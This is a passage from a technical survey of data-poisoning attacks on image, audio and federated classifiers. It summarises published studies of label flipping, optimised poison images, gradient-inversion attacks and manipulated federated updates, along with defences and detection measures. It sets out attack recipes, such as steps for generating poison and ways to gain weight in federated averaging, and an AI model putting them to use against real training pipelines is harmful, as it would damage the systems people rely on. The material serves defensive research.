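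Li and colleagues trained ViT-S with 20% of the labels flipped. After two epochs, the model's predictions disagreed with 22% of the training labels, so it had fitted few of the false ones. After 40 epochs they disagreed with only 0.2%, so it had fitted nearly all of them. Test accuracy had peaked well before then.

Early stopping is meant to end training before a network memorises false labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that it hardly helps some large networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled photographs and added 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. Small or shallow networks became less accurate on new photographs of cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger and deeper networks were most accurate after fitting every random label, and they hardly deteriorated afterwards.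 The pattern was similar when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out exact learning curves for a simpler learner with a fixed kernel. Its best stopping time depends on the balance between the part of the kernel that learns the general rule and the part that stores individual labels. At one particular balance, fitting every label gives a lower test error than stopping at any earlier time. They do not explain how large neural networks arrive at something similar.

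These results do not necessarily contradict the CIFAR-10 losses, because a network can keep improving until the end of training and still finish less accurate than it would have been with clean labels. The noise was also milder, since about half of the random labels on cats and dogs were correct by chance, leaving about 10% of the training labels false. Li and colleagues used much higher noise rates, ten classes and networks pretrained on other images. It is unclear which of these differences determines whether early stopping helps.

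Defenders can also change how the network learns. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) first trained networks on the images without labels, which raised their later accuracy under label noise. The gain was larger at higher noise rates. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) replaced cross-entropy with a loss designed for false labels, and reached 83.2% accuracy at the end of training on CIFAR-10 with 60% random flips. The accuracy lost to a given share of random flips therefore depends heavily on the training method, even on the same dataset.

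### Dataset size

More training data can compensate for a large share of false labels. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues on an artificial checkerboard pattern, a decision tree needed about 400 training examples to reach 95% accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped, and about 4,000 when 40% were flipped.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested much heavier noise by adding randomly labelled images to the training data. A network trained on 100 randomly labelled digits for every clean one still reached 91% accuracy. A tenth of the random labels were correct by chance, so 89% of all labels were false, just under the 90% expected if every label were random. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for every clean one, the best network reached 85%. On ImageNet, with five for every clean one, a network's top five guesses included the correct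 category for 70% of test images.

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of correct examples. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Random labels push the parameters in conflicting directions that roughly cancel, while the effects of correct labels add up. Averaging over more examples at each training step therefore helped, as did taking smaller steps.

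The networks trained by Rolnick and colleagues did much better on CIFAR-10 than those of Li and colleagues, although a larger share of their training labels was false. Adding mislabelled examples preserved all the correct ones, but it also made memorisation harder, because the added examples reused the same images. One photograph appeared several times with conflicting labels, and no network could fit them all. Rolnick and colleagues tested whether this mattered by adding new images instead of repeats to a set of digits, and accuracy was about the same. Photographs, which are harder to classify, might give a different result.

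The damage also depends on what the inserted images show. When Rolnick and colleagues took them from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Images of random noise did no measurable harm. An attacker who inserts randomly labelled images therefore does more damage if they show the classes the victim's model is trained to recognise.

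### Forty-eight trucks labelled as cars

Random flips across all classes waste much of the attacker's effort because the false labels counteract one another. An attacker can concentrate the flips by relabelling examples of one class as a single other class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tried this on a network that identifies vehicles from their sound at road junctions in Melbourne. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings in six classes, with cars making up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled some of the trucks in the training data as cars.

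| Trucks relabelled | Share of all recordings | Test trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 1% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 2% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

After only 48 label flips, the network classified nearly every truck as a car, but its overall accuracy did not change. The percentages are averages over three runs and are consistent with a test set of just 39 trucks, so small differences between the rows mean little.

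The 0.5% rate understates how much of the truck class was mislabelled. Dahme estimates that the training data held about 182 trucks, so 48 flips mislabelled about 26% of them. The 192 flips in the last row exceed that estimate and must have relabelled practically every truck, but relabelling a quarter of them apparently did just as much harm.

About 134 trucks kept their correct label. This is a clear majority, and the one-half limit suggests that a learner with plenty of data could still have recognised the class, but 134 recordings are few for a neural network, as Dahme acknowledges. There are also about 31 cars for every truck, so even an unusual kind of car noise can be as common as typical truck noise. Suppose 60% of the vehicles that make a certain sound are trucks and 40% are cars. If 26% of the trucks are relabelled as cars, only 44% of these recordings are still labelled "truck",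 and "car" becomes the more common label. More than 68% of the vehicles would have to be trucks for "truck" to remain the more common label.

Dahme did not compare the poisoned network with one trained without the 48 mislabelled recordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the false labels and how much from the loss of correct ones. Dahme tested a backdoor version, which also added a bright square to the spectrogram (the image of the sound on which the network trains). The poisoned network classified 94.9% of trucks as cars with or without the square.

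### A limit on the visible loss

Overall accuracy can hide the failure of a rare class, because it is an average weighted by class size. If trucks make up a share β of the test data, then

overall accuracy = β · (accuracy on trucks) + (1 − β) · (accuracy on everything else).

Accuracy on trucks can fall at most from 100% to 0%. If accuracy on everything else stays the same, overall accuracy can fall by at most β, the trucks' share of the test set, which is 2.7 percentage points here. In a test set with equal numbers of all six classes, the same failure could lower overall accuracy by up to 16.7 points.

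Dahme presents this bound as valid for any network and any attack method, but it holds only if the damage stays within the class. An attack on trucks that also made the network misclassify cars could lower overall accuracy by more than the bound. The bound also depends on the class's share of the test data, which can differ from its share of the training data if the two sets have different mixes of classes.

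The bound allows a loss of up to 2.7 points but does not explain why the recorded loss after 48 flips was zero. If the clean network had recognised nearly all trucks, the poisoned network's failure to recognise them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either something offset that loss, or the clean network had recognised fewer trucks and mistaken the rest for something other than cars. The clean network may, for example, have mistaken some cars for trucks when the poisoned one did not. Because cars are so common, an improvement of about three points in accuracy on cars would have been enough to offset the loss. Overall accuracy was a weak test anyway, since a program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only about three points below the real network.

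### Which measures reveal the damage

The most direct check is recall, the share of each class's test examples that the model classifies correctly. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of every class in the traffic data, and an attack lowers this to 4% for trucks alone:

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 87.7% |
| Average recall over the six classes | 90.0% | 75.7% |
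| Recall for trucks | 90.0% | 4.0% |

Average recall, also called balanced accuracy, gives all classes equal weight and so shows a much larger drop than overall accuracy. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each class for examples of each true class, shows which classes it predicts for the trucks it misclassifies.

Another common measure is the F1 score, which combines recall with precision:

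F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

With a recall of 4%, the F1 score for trucks cannot exceed 8%, even if every "truck" answer is correct (100% precision). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments with random flips, it fell by the same amount as accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points, as expected when classes are of equal size and the damage is spread among them. A fall in macro-F1 with little change in accuracy suggests that the damage is concentrated in a small class.

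These measures depend on correct test labels and enough examples of each class. With 39 trucks in the test set, a single recording changes recall by 2.6 points, so recall can reveal a near-total failure but not a small decline. If the attacker has also relabelled the test trucks as cars, trucks that the network misclassifies as cars count as correct.

Dahme therefore recommends storing a cryptographic fingerprint of the label files, which changes if even one label changes, and checking it before training. This would detect an attacker's later edits to the files, but not false labels that an annotator supplied before the fingerprint existed.

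## Optimised poison against neural networks

A few percent of false labels usually reduces a neural network's accuracy only slightly, so an attacker who wants to do more damage has to compute the malicious examples. In 2022, Lu and colleagues added computed images equal to 3% of a benign set of photographs, and the accuracy of an image network fell by 5.5 percentage points. The same number of mislabelled photographs reduced it by only 0.2 points. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Lu, Kamath and Yu raised the loss to 13.7 points, although their malicious images could contain pixel values outside the range of real ones. In both papers, 100% poison means as many malicious examples as benign ones.

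### Why the gradient is expensive

The gradient attack on support vector machines (SVMs) moves a malicious point in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest. In a neural network, changing one pixel of one malicious image slightly changes an early training update. That changes the parameters the next update starts from, which affects every later update until training ends. The attacker needs to know the combined effect of these changes on the finished model.

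If training has reached a minimum of the loss, a formula gives the effect without retraining:

rate of change of validation loss = −(∂g/∂x) · H⁻¹ · v.

Here x is the malicious input, g is the gradient of the training loss and v is the gradient of the validation loss, both taken with respect to the model's parameters. The Hessian, H, contains the rate at which each component of g changes with each parameter, so it has one row and one column per parameter. For a small image network with 450,000 parameters, H has about 200 billion entries and would take up about 800 gigabytes. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

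Conjugate gradients, a standard method, can compute H⁻¹v without building H. But Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that the formula still needs a very precisely trained model, and people usually stop training a neural network well before it reaches that precision.

Their own attack trains the model for a limited number of steps, then works backwards through them and adds up the malicious example's influence on each update. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the attack recovers them by undoing the updates one at a time.

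The researchers tested the attack on spam filters with 100 training emails. When malicious examples made up 15% of the training data, the error rose to about 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden units. They also attacked a larger network, with 450,000 parameters, by adding ten malicious images to 1,000 handwritten digits (only 1s, 5s and 6s). Its error hardly rose, but the error of logistic regression went from 2% to 4.3% under the same conditions.

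### A game between attacker and learner

Lu and colleagues tried the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST set of digits. It ran for 2,153 hours, about 90 days, and lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network (a network that looks for the same local patterns all over an image) by 0.09 points. The attack computes poisoned images one at a time, so its running time grows with their number. It also does less damage to larger training sets, even when the percentage of poisoned images is the same.

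Their alternative treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker chooses the malicious examples and the learner responds by training on the poisoned set. This is the two-level problem from the SVM attacks, but the attacker now adjusts the parameters θ of a second network, which generates all the malicious images together. The two sides take turns:

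θ ← θ + α · dL(D_val)/dθ (the attacker raises the validation loss),

w ← w − β · ∂L(D_p)/∂w (the learner lowers the training loss).

The constants α and β set the step sizes, and w stands for the learner's parameters. The first derivative includes the effect of θ on the learner's response. The attack estimates this effect with the Hessian formula and conjugate gradients.

The attack proceeds as follows:

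1. The attacker trains the generator to reproduce benign images, so that its output starts out looking real.
2. The generator takes a sample of training images with their labels and returns altered images. The labels stay the same.
3. The attacker updates the generator once, and the learner then takes 20 training steps. They repeat this for 200 passes through the data.
4. The researchers add the final images to the benign set and train a new model from scratch.

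For MNIST, 3% came to 1,260 malicious images. The attack on the convolutional network took 75 hours, and using more images would not have made it slower. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on clean test images. ResNet-18 is a standard image network with 18 layers.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poison | Loss from 3% mislabelled images | Loss from 3% computed images |
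|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

The researchers mislabelled digits by changing each label y to 10 − y, so the comparison is not quite with random flips. Taken literally, this rule also leaves every 5 correctly labelled. Still, more mislabelling would hardly have strengthened the attack. When the researchers added as many mislabelled digits as there were benign ones, the two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy.

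Computed images more than doubled the error rates of the convolutional network on MNIST and of ResNet-18, although the losses in accuracy look small. ResNet-18 also lost more than three points of accuracy, the amount that 3% of poison can take from a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors.

### Aiming for damaged parameters

The 2023 paper first compares poisoning with a cruder attack, in which an attacker overwrites a trained model's parameters directly. Changing the convolutional network's parameters by half their overall size cut its accuracy on MNIST by 24.8 points. The 2022 poison had changed the parameters more, by 74%, but reduced accuracy by only 1.1 points. Lu and colleagues therefore asked whether any training data could make a model learn the more harmful parameters.

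Their method, Gradient Canceling, first finds a set of damaged parameters w close to the original ones. It then adjusts the malicious images until w is a stationary point of training, which means that the average gradient there is zero and gradient descent would leave w unchanged. If g(D) and g(D_m) are the average gradients at w on the benign and malicious examples, and ε is the number of malicious examples per benign one, the condition is

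g(D) + ε · g(D_m) = 0.

The parameters w stay fixed throughout, so the attacker does not have to retrain the model after each change to the poison. The malicious images start as copies of benign ones and keep their labels.

For logistic regression with two classes, this condition implies a minimum amount of poison. Let s be an example's score under w, counted as positive if w gives the example its stated label and negative if not. The example's loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). If w grows slightly in size without changing direction, the loss changes at the rate

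−s / (1 + e^s).

This rate is positive for a misclassified example, because a larger w makes the wrong answer more confident. Damaged parameters misclassify many benign examples, so the benign data push training towards a smaller w. The malicious examples have to push towards a larger w, and only those that w classifies as labelled can do so. Their push is limited, because confidently classified examples have almost no loss left and barely classified ones have scores close to zero. The strongest possible push is 0.28, at a score of about 1.28.

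Let R be the average rate on the benign examples. The two sides can balance only if 0.28 · ε is at least R, so the threshold is

τ = R / 0.28, or about 3.6 · R.

If R is negative, the threshold is zero. Linear regression with a squared loss has no threshold, because a single example can have unlimited influence on the fitted model.

If the damaged parameters give every benign example a score of −1, every prediction is wrong, R is 0.73 and τ is 2.6, which means 260 malicious examples for every 100 benign ones. If every score is −0.1 instead, every prediction is still wrong, but τ is only 0.19. The threshold therefore depends on the particular parameters, not only on how much accuracy is lost. An attacker can lower it by aiming for a less confident model that makes the same mistakes. When the researchers halved the target parameters for logistic regression on MNIST, τ fell from 1.15 to 0.54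 and the accuracy lost to 3% poison rose from 23 to 44 points.

### Results below and above the threshold

In a test on 200 artificial points in a plane, the researchers chose parameters that misclassified every point. As the theory predicts, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 100% to zero once the amount of poison reached τ.

Image data showed no such jump. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost after training from scratch on the poisoned set. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

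| Dataset and model | Loss from overwriting parameters | Threshold τ | Loss at 3% poison | Loss at 10% | Loss at 100% | Loss at τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
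| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 |

At the threshold, poisoning reduced each model's accuracy nearly as much as overwriting its parameters would have. But most of the models had lost more than half that much with only 3% or 10% poison. Below the threshold, the attack can't make training settle on exactly the chosen parameters, but it can still produce a model that is nearly as bad. Increasing the poison beyond 10% did little further damage, also partly because of the choice of target, since the attack aims to match the target's loss and not to exceed it.

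These thresholds are less firm than the theory for two classes suggests. The proven threshold is only about a quarter of the value in the table for ten classes, and about an eleventh for 200 classes. The researchers used the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. For neural networks, passing the proven threshold is necessary but does not guarantee that suitable malicious data exist.

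### Whether the poison looks like real data

The losses in the second table come from images whose pixel values could go beyond the range found in the benign set. When the researchers limited the values to that range, 3% poison reduced the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 11.3 points instead of about 23. The loss fell from 6.1 to 3.3 points for the fully connected network and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional one. These lower figures better indicate what an attacker could achieve with ordinary image files. They are still two to five times the losses from the 2022 attack. The researchers report this test only for digits, so it is unclear how much of the 13.7-point loss on photographs would remain.

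In the 2022 study, the images made for neural networks closely resemble the originals and carry the correct labels, so a person checking the data would probably accept them. Those made for logistic regression look altered. Muñoz-González and colleagues saw the same contrast in their malicious digits. When the generator was not first trained to reproduce real images, its images looked unnatural and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

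Automatic checks had mixed success. Removing the 3% of training examples with the highest loss hardly weakened the 2022 attack. A method called Sever, which removes examples with unusual gradients, reduced the convolutional network's drop in accuracy from 1.11 to 0.98 points. It worked better against Gradient Canceling, reducing the drop from 9.6 to 5.6 points, or from 5.9 to 4.4 when the pixel values were within the normal range.

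Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, trains many separate models on small parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. With 1,200 parts, the convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.1% to 95.5% even without poison. This 3.6-point drop is larger than the 2.8 points the undefended network lost to Gradient Canceling at 0.8% poison.

### Other architectures and new training runs

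An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to compute the poison against a substitute model. Lu and colleagues tested every combination of their three MNIST models at 3% poison. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Model used to compute the poison | Logistic regression as victim | Fully connected network as victim | Convolutional network as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
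| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison computed against the convolutional network worked on all three models, and did slightly more harm to logistic regression than poison computed against logistic regression itself. Poison computed against either of the other two models lost most of its effect when used on a different model. Muñoz-González and colleagues had found no useful transfer between a convolutional network and logistic regression in either direction, but they used only ten malicious images, and the poison computed against the network hardly affected the network itself. Neither result is much evidence about large modern networks. The attacker in both experiments also had the victim's training data.

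The damage survives retraining. Lu and colleagues trained each victim from scratch in both papers, so the accuracy losses they measured do not depend on starting from a model the attacker had already damaged. However, they trained the victim with the settings the attacker expected, and in the 2023 experiments they used the same random seed for every attack. A network can have many stationary points, and a different starting point or training method might lead it to a less harmful one.

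Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced neural networks to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% poison. They started from gradient attacks, which send false updates directly to the training process, and reconstructed data points that produce the same harmful gradients. They describe this as a worst-case scenario. A data point produces the intended gradient only at the parameters for which the attacker computed it, so the attack probably needs close knowledge of the training run. The result shows that neural networks have no general resistance to small amounts of poison, but is a poor estimate of what a fixed set of images on a website could do.

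*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also uses gradients computed through the training process to poison data, with Gradient Canceling as the baseline.

### Datasets that resist poisoning

The same amount of poison does far more damage on some datasets than on others. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers, with malicious examples equal to 3% of the benign set. The attacks did about equally well on any one dataset, but the increase in error ranged from 2.4 to 33.1 percentage points. These are the results for linear SVMs:

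| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase in error (points) | Class gap ÷ spread | Class gap ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
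| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The class gap is the distance between the clean classifier's average scores for the two classes. The spread is the standard deviation of scores within a class, and the permitted range is the distance between the lowest and highest scores a malicious example could have. The researchers computed these measures only on test examples that the clean classifier got right.

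Datasets held up best when they had a wide gap between classes, little spread within each class and a narrow permitted range for poisoned points. That range is about 100 times the gap in the Enron email data, but about four times the gap for the digits 1 and 7. A classifier's error without poison is a poor guide to its vulnerability. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary almost eliminated that error but left the classifier just as vulnerable.

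Suya and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the damage. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the poisoned classifier's error is no higher than its average loss on benign data. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the poisoned set, which therefore can't exceed the loss that the clean classifier would have on that set. If the permitted range includes the boundary, this gives

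error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε · (1 + permitted range).

With a clean loss of 0.05, 3% poison and a permitted range of 4, the error cannot exceed 20%. With a range of 40, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which does not restrict the error at all. The limit is too loose to predict the actual loss. The link between the measures and the damage is so far a correlation across a few datasets.

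Better features may offer some protection. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from image networks at different stages of training. As the features improved, the classes moved further apart relative to both their spread and the permitted range, and the same attacks did less harm. The results were similar for networks trained without images of trucks or ships. The networks' own training data contained no poison in any of these tests.

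## Mislabelled data from participants in federated learning

An attacker who takes part in federated learning does not have to disguise mislabelled examples, because nobody else sees them. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated 50 participants training an image network together, 40% of whom relabelled their photographs of dogs as cats. The finished network recognised no dogs, although its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that real attackers could hardly control more than 0.1% of participants, and that at that level mislabelled data lowers a model's accuracy by a few points at most.

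### Federated averaging

Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its phone keyboard, Gboard, and Apple uses it for speech recognition in Siri. The participants may be thousands to billions of phones, or a small group of organisations such as banks and hospitals. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A central server selects some of the participants and sends them the current global model.
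2. Each selected participant trains the model on its own data.
3. Each sends back its new parameters, or the difference between them and the old ones, which is its update.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the result becomes the next global model.

If the server selects k participants in round r, and participant i returns the parameters θ_(r,i), the new global model is

θ_r = (θ_(r,1) + … + θ_(r,k)) / k.

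This is federated averaging with equal weights. Other versions, including the original one from 2017, weight each participant by its number of training examples.

### What gives a participant influence

If the server selects participants at random, the average weight of malicious participants in the global model equals their share of all participants, so this share is much like a poisoning rate. But in any one round, their weight may be zero or very large. The table shows how often at least one malicious participant takes part, for the two system sizes that the studies simulated.

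| All participants | Malicious participants | Selected per round | Rounds with at least one malicious participant | Weight of each selected participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 (10%) | 5 | 42% | 20% |
| 50 | 20 (40%) | 5 | 93% | 20% |
| 34,000 | 34 (0.1%) | 50 | 5% | 2% |
| 34,000 | 3 (0.01%) | 50 | 0.4% | 2% |

With 20 malicious participants out of 50, they also form a majority in 31% of rounds.

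Federated learning systems do not always select participants at random. Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest participants' phones are unavailable during the day. An attacker can take part more often by keeping devices plugged in. If each of the five places has a 90% probability of going to a malicious participant, an attacker with at least five devices holds 4.5 places on average.

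A participant's influence also depends on how much data it has. Suppose the server weights participants by their number of examples and selects four honest participants and a malicious one, each with 100 examples. The malicious one has a weight of 20%. If it claims to have 1,600 examples, its weight rises to 80%, and the server can't inspect the data to check. Even with equal weights, a participant with more data takes more training steps, so its model can move further from the global model before the server averages the results.

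### Relabelling one class

Tolpegin and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 photographs and the Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing. They divided the images at random among 50 participants, so everyone had similar data, and trained for 200 rounds with five participants in each. Every malicious participant relabelled all its images of one source class as a target class, then trained as normal. The attack requires no knowledge of the model and no changes to the software.

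Each participant held 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, about 100 of them of dogs. If 10% of participants mislabelled their dog photographs, 10% of all dog photographs had the wrong label, which was 1% of all training images. The last three columns show the drop in recall for the source class (the class whose images were mislabelled), in percentage points averaged over ten runs.

| Malicious participants | False labels among all images | Dogs relabelled as cats | Trousers relabelled as dresses | Shirts relabelled as T-shirts |
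|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 0.4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 2% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 3% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 4% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

The network recognised 69.2% of dogs without an attack, but it stopped recognising them when 40% of participants were malicious, even though 60% of the dogs in the training data still had the right label. This is partly because many dogs look like cats, so false labels can outnumber correct ones among similar images, as with trucks that sound like cars. The rounds in which most participants were malicious must also have contributed.

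Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying every dog should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. It fell by only 3.9, so the network must have improved on other classes, presumably cats, since a network that answers "cat" more often also gets more cats right. In another set of runs, with 10% malicious participants, recall for dogs fell by 6.1 points and recall for cats rose by 3.0, while the other classes hardly changed. As with the relabelled trucks, overall accuracy poorly reflected the failure of one class.

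An attack on two classes that the network rarely confused did at least as much damage as an attack on two that it often confused. Without poisoned data, the network misclassified 200 test dogs as cats and only 16 test airplanes as birds. When 40% of participants relabelled airplanes as birds, recall for airplanes fell by 73 points, slightly more than recall for dogs fell when participants relabelled dogs as cats.

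### Early and late attacks

The damage fades quickly once malicious participants stop taking part. When they were active only in the first 75 rounds, the network ended with about the same recall as one that had never been poisoned, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. In one CIFAR-10 example where the attack began after round 75, the final recall was about 10 points lower than without an attack.

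Much depended on who happened to take part in the last round. This table compares runs with 10% malicious participants.

| Source and target class | Final recall with a malicious participant in the last round | Final recall with only honest participants in it |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Automobile to truck | 77.3% | 89.4% |
| Dog to cat | 57.5% | 73.1% |
| Trouser to dress | 84.3% | 96.3% |
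| Coat to shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% |

A single malicious participant has a weight of 20% in such a round, but would have far less in a system that averages hundreds of updates. The server could also avoid some of this loss by using only trusted participants, if it has any, in the last few rounds. The attacker's best plan is to take part often in the later rounds. When at least 10% of participants were malicious and their availability was raised, Tolpegin and colleagues recorded average recall losses of more than 20 points over the last 125 rounds.

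### Finding the malicious participants

The server can compare participants' updates, even though it cannot check their labels. Tolpegin and colleagues proposed examining only the parameters that feed the network's output for the class under attack, because relabelling that class changes them distinctively. The server collects these parts of the updates over many rounds, puts them on a common scale and reduces each to two numbers with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the procedure for every class.

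The honest and malicious updates formed visibly separate groups when plotted as points, even when only 2% of participants were malicious. The method needs no clean test data, which a server may not have. But the researchers judged it by these plots and did not report how many honest participants an automatic rule would exclude. The test was also easy because all honest participants had similar data and the malicious ones relabelled every image of the source class. The researchers left for later work the cases where participants have dissimilar data or attackers relabel only some of their images.

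### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

A participant who controls the training software can send any update, even one that doesn't come from training data. This attack, called model poisoning, is far stronger than mislabelling data when the server takes a plain average of the updates. One participant can shift the average of 50 updates by a given amount by sending an update 50 times as large. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which the attacker trains the model to make more errors and multiplies the resulting update by a number such as 10²⁰. The global model stops learning as soon as the server selects one such participant.

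Mislabelled data can produce only updates that honest training on some dataset would produce, which limits their size and direction. But the attacker does not have to break into the phone's software, so poisoning data on many phones is easier than manipulating their updates. The malicious participant also follows the training procedure exactly, which makes the attack harder for the server to detect.

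### How many participants an attacker can control

Earlier research on attacks that lower overall accuracy often assumed that a fifth or more of participants were malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of participants when poisoning data and 0.01% when manipulating updates. These limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not measurements of real attacks. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs federated learning systems.

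The simulations had 34,000 participants for FEMNIST (handwritten characters), 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase (shopping records). Each malicious participant trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, whereas an honest one had about 20 examples for FEMNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. The attacker got this many by pooling data from all the compromised devices and adding slightly altered copies. The table shows accuracy when the server took a plain average of participants' updates.

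| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% of participants | Manipulated updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for manipulated updates. The CIFAR-10 figure for updates is also hard to interpret, because 0.01% of 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant.

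The small losses from manipulated updates depend on how the researchers measured accuracy. They took the highest accuracy the model reached during training, while Tolpegin and colleagues measured it after the last round. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of participants is about three, and the server would select one of them in two or three of the 500 rounds. The researchers say the model stops learning after the first such selection. The best model from before then may still have been good, but the server would have to notice the collapse and go back to that model. Poisoned data cause no such collapse, so the choice of measure matters less for the figures in the third column.

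Shejwalkar and colleagues also recommend limiting how much data each participant may use. They think a realistic attacker could have up to 100 times as much as the average honest participant. Within that limit, poisoned data caused a negligible loss of accuracy if the server used one of the more robust kinds of averaging. With a plain average, the loss varied between datasets. When the participants were organisations such as banks, they found that poisoned data from a small share of customers had no effect.

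Their case is strongest for very large systems and for attacks on overall accuracy. They did not test whether 0.1% of participants could ruin recall for one class, and they note in their review of earlier work that simple label flips can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences. A system with 1,000 participants is also easier to infiltrate than Gboard. At their estimate of $25 per phone, an attacker could buy enough devices to make up about 10% of such a system for roughly $2,500.

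### Turning an update attack into poisoned data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, in some systems, an attacker can do as much harm with poisoned data as with manipulated updates. Their proof covers personalised federated learning, where each user has a local model and a penalty keeps it close to the global one.

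Suppose the model has a single parameter, ten honest users all have the value 0, and an attacker wants the global value to be 1. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the global value is the average of the eleven local ones, so the attacker needs a local value of 11. The attacker makes up random inputs, gives them the labels a model with the value 11 would predict, and trains honestly on them. With enough examples, the local value approaches 11 and the global value approaches 1.

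In a test on handwritten digits, one attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each. The attacker first used manipulated updates to push the global model towards labelling every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, which would reduce accuracy to zero. The attack worked, and the researchers then converted it into poisoned data. The manipulated updates failed when the penalty grew in proportion to the distance rather than its square. Each user then has limited influence on the global model, so in the one-parameter example the global value is the median and stays at 0.

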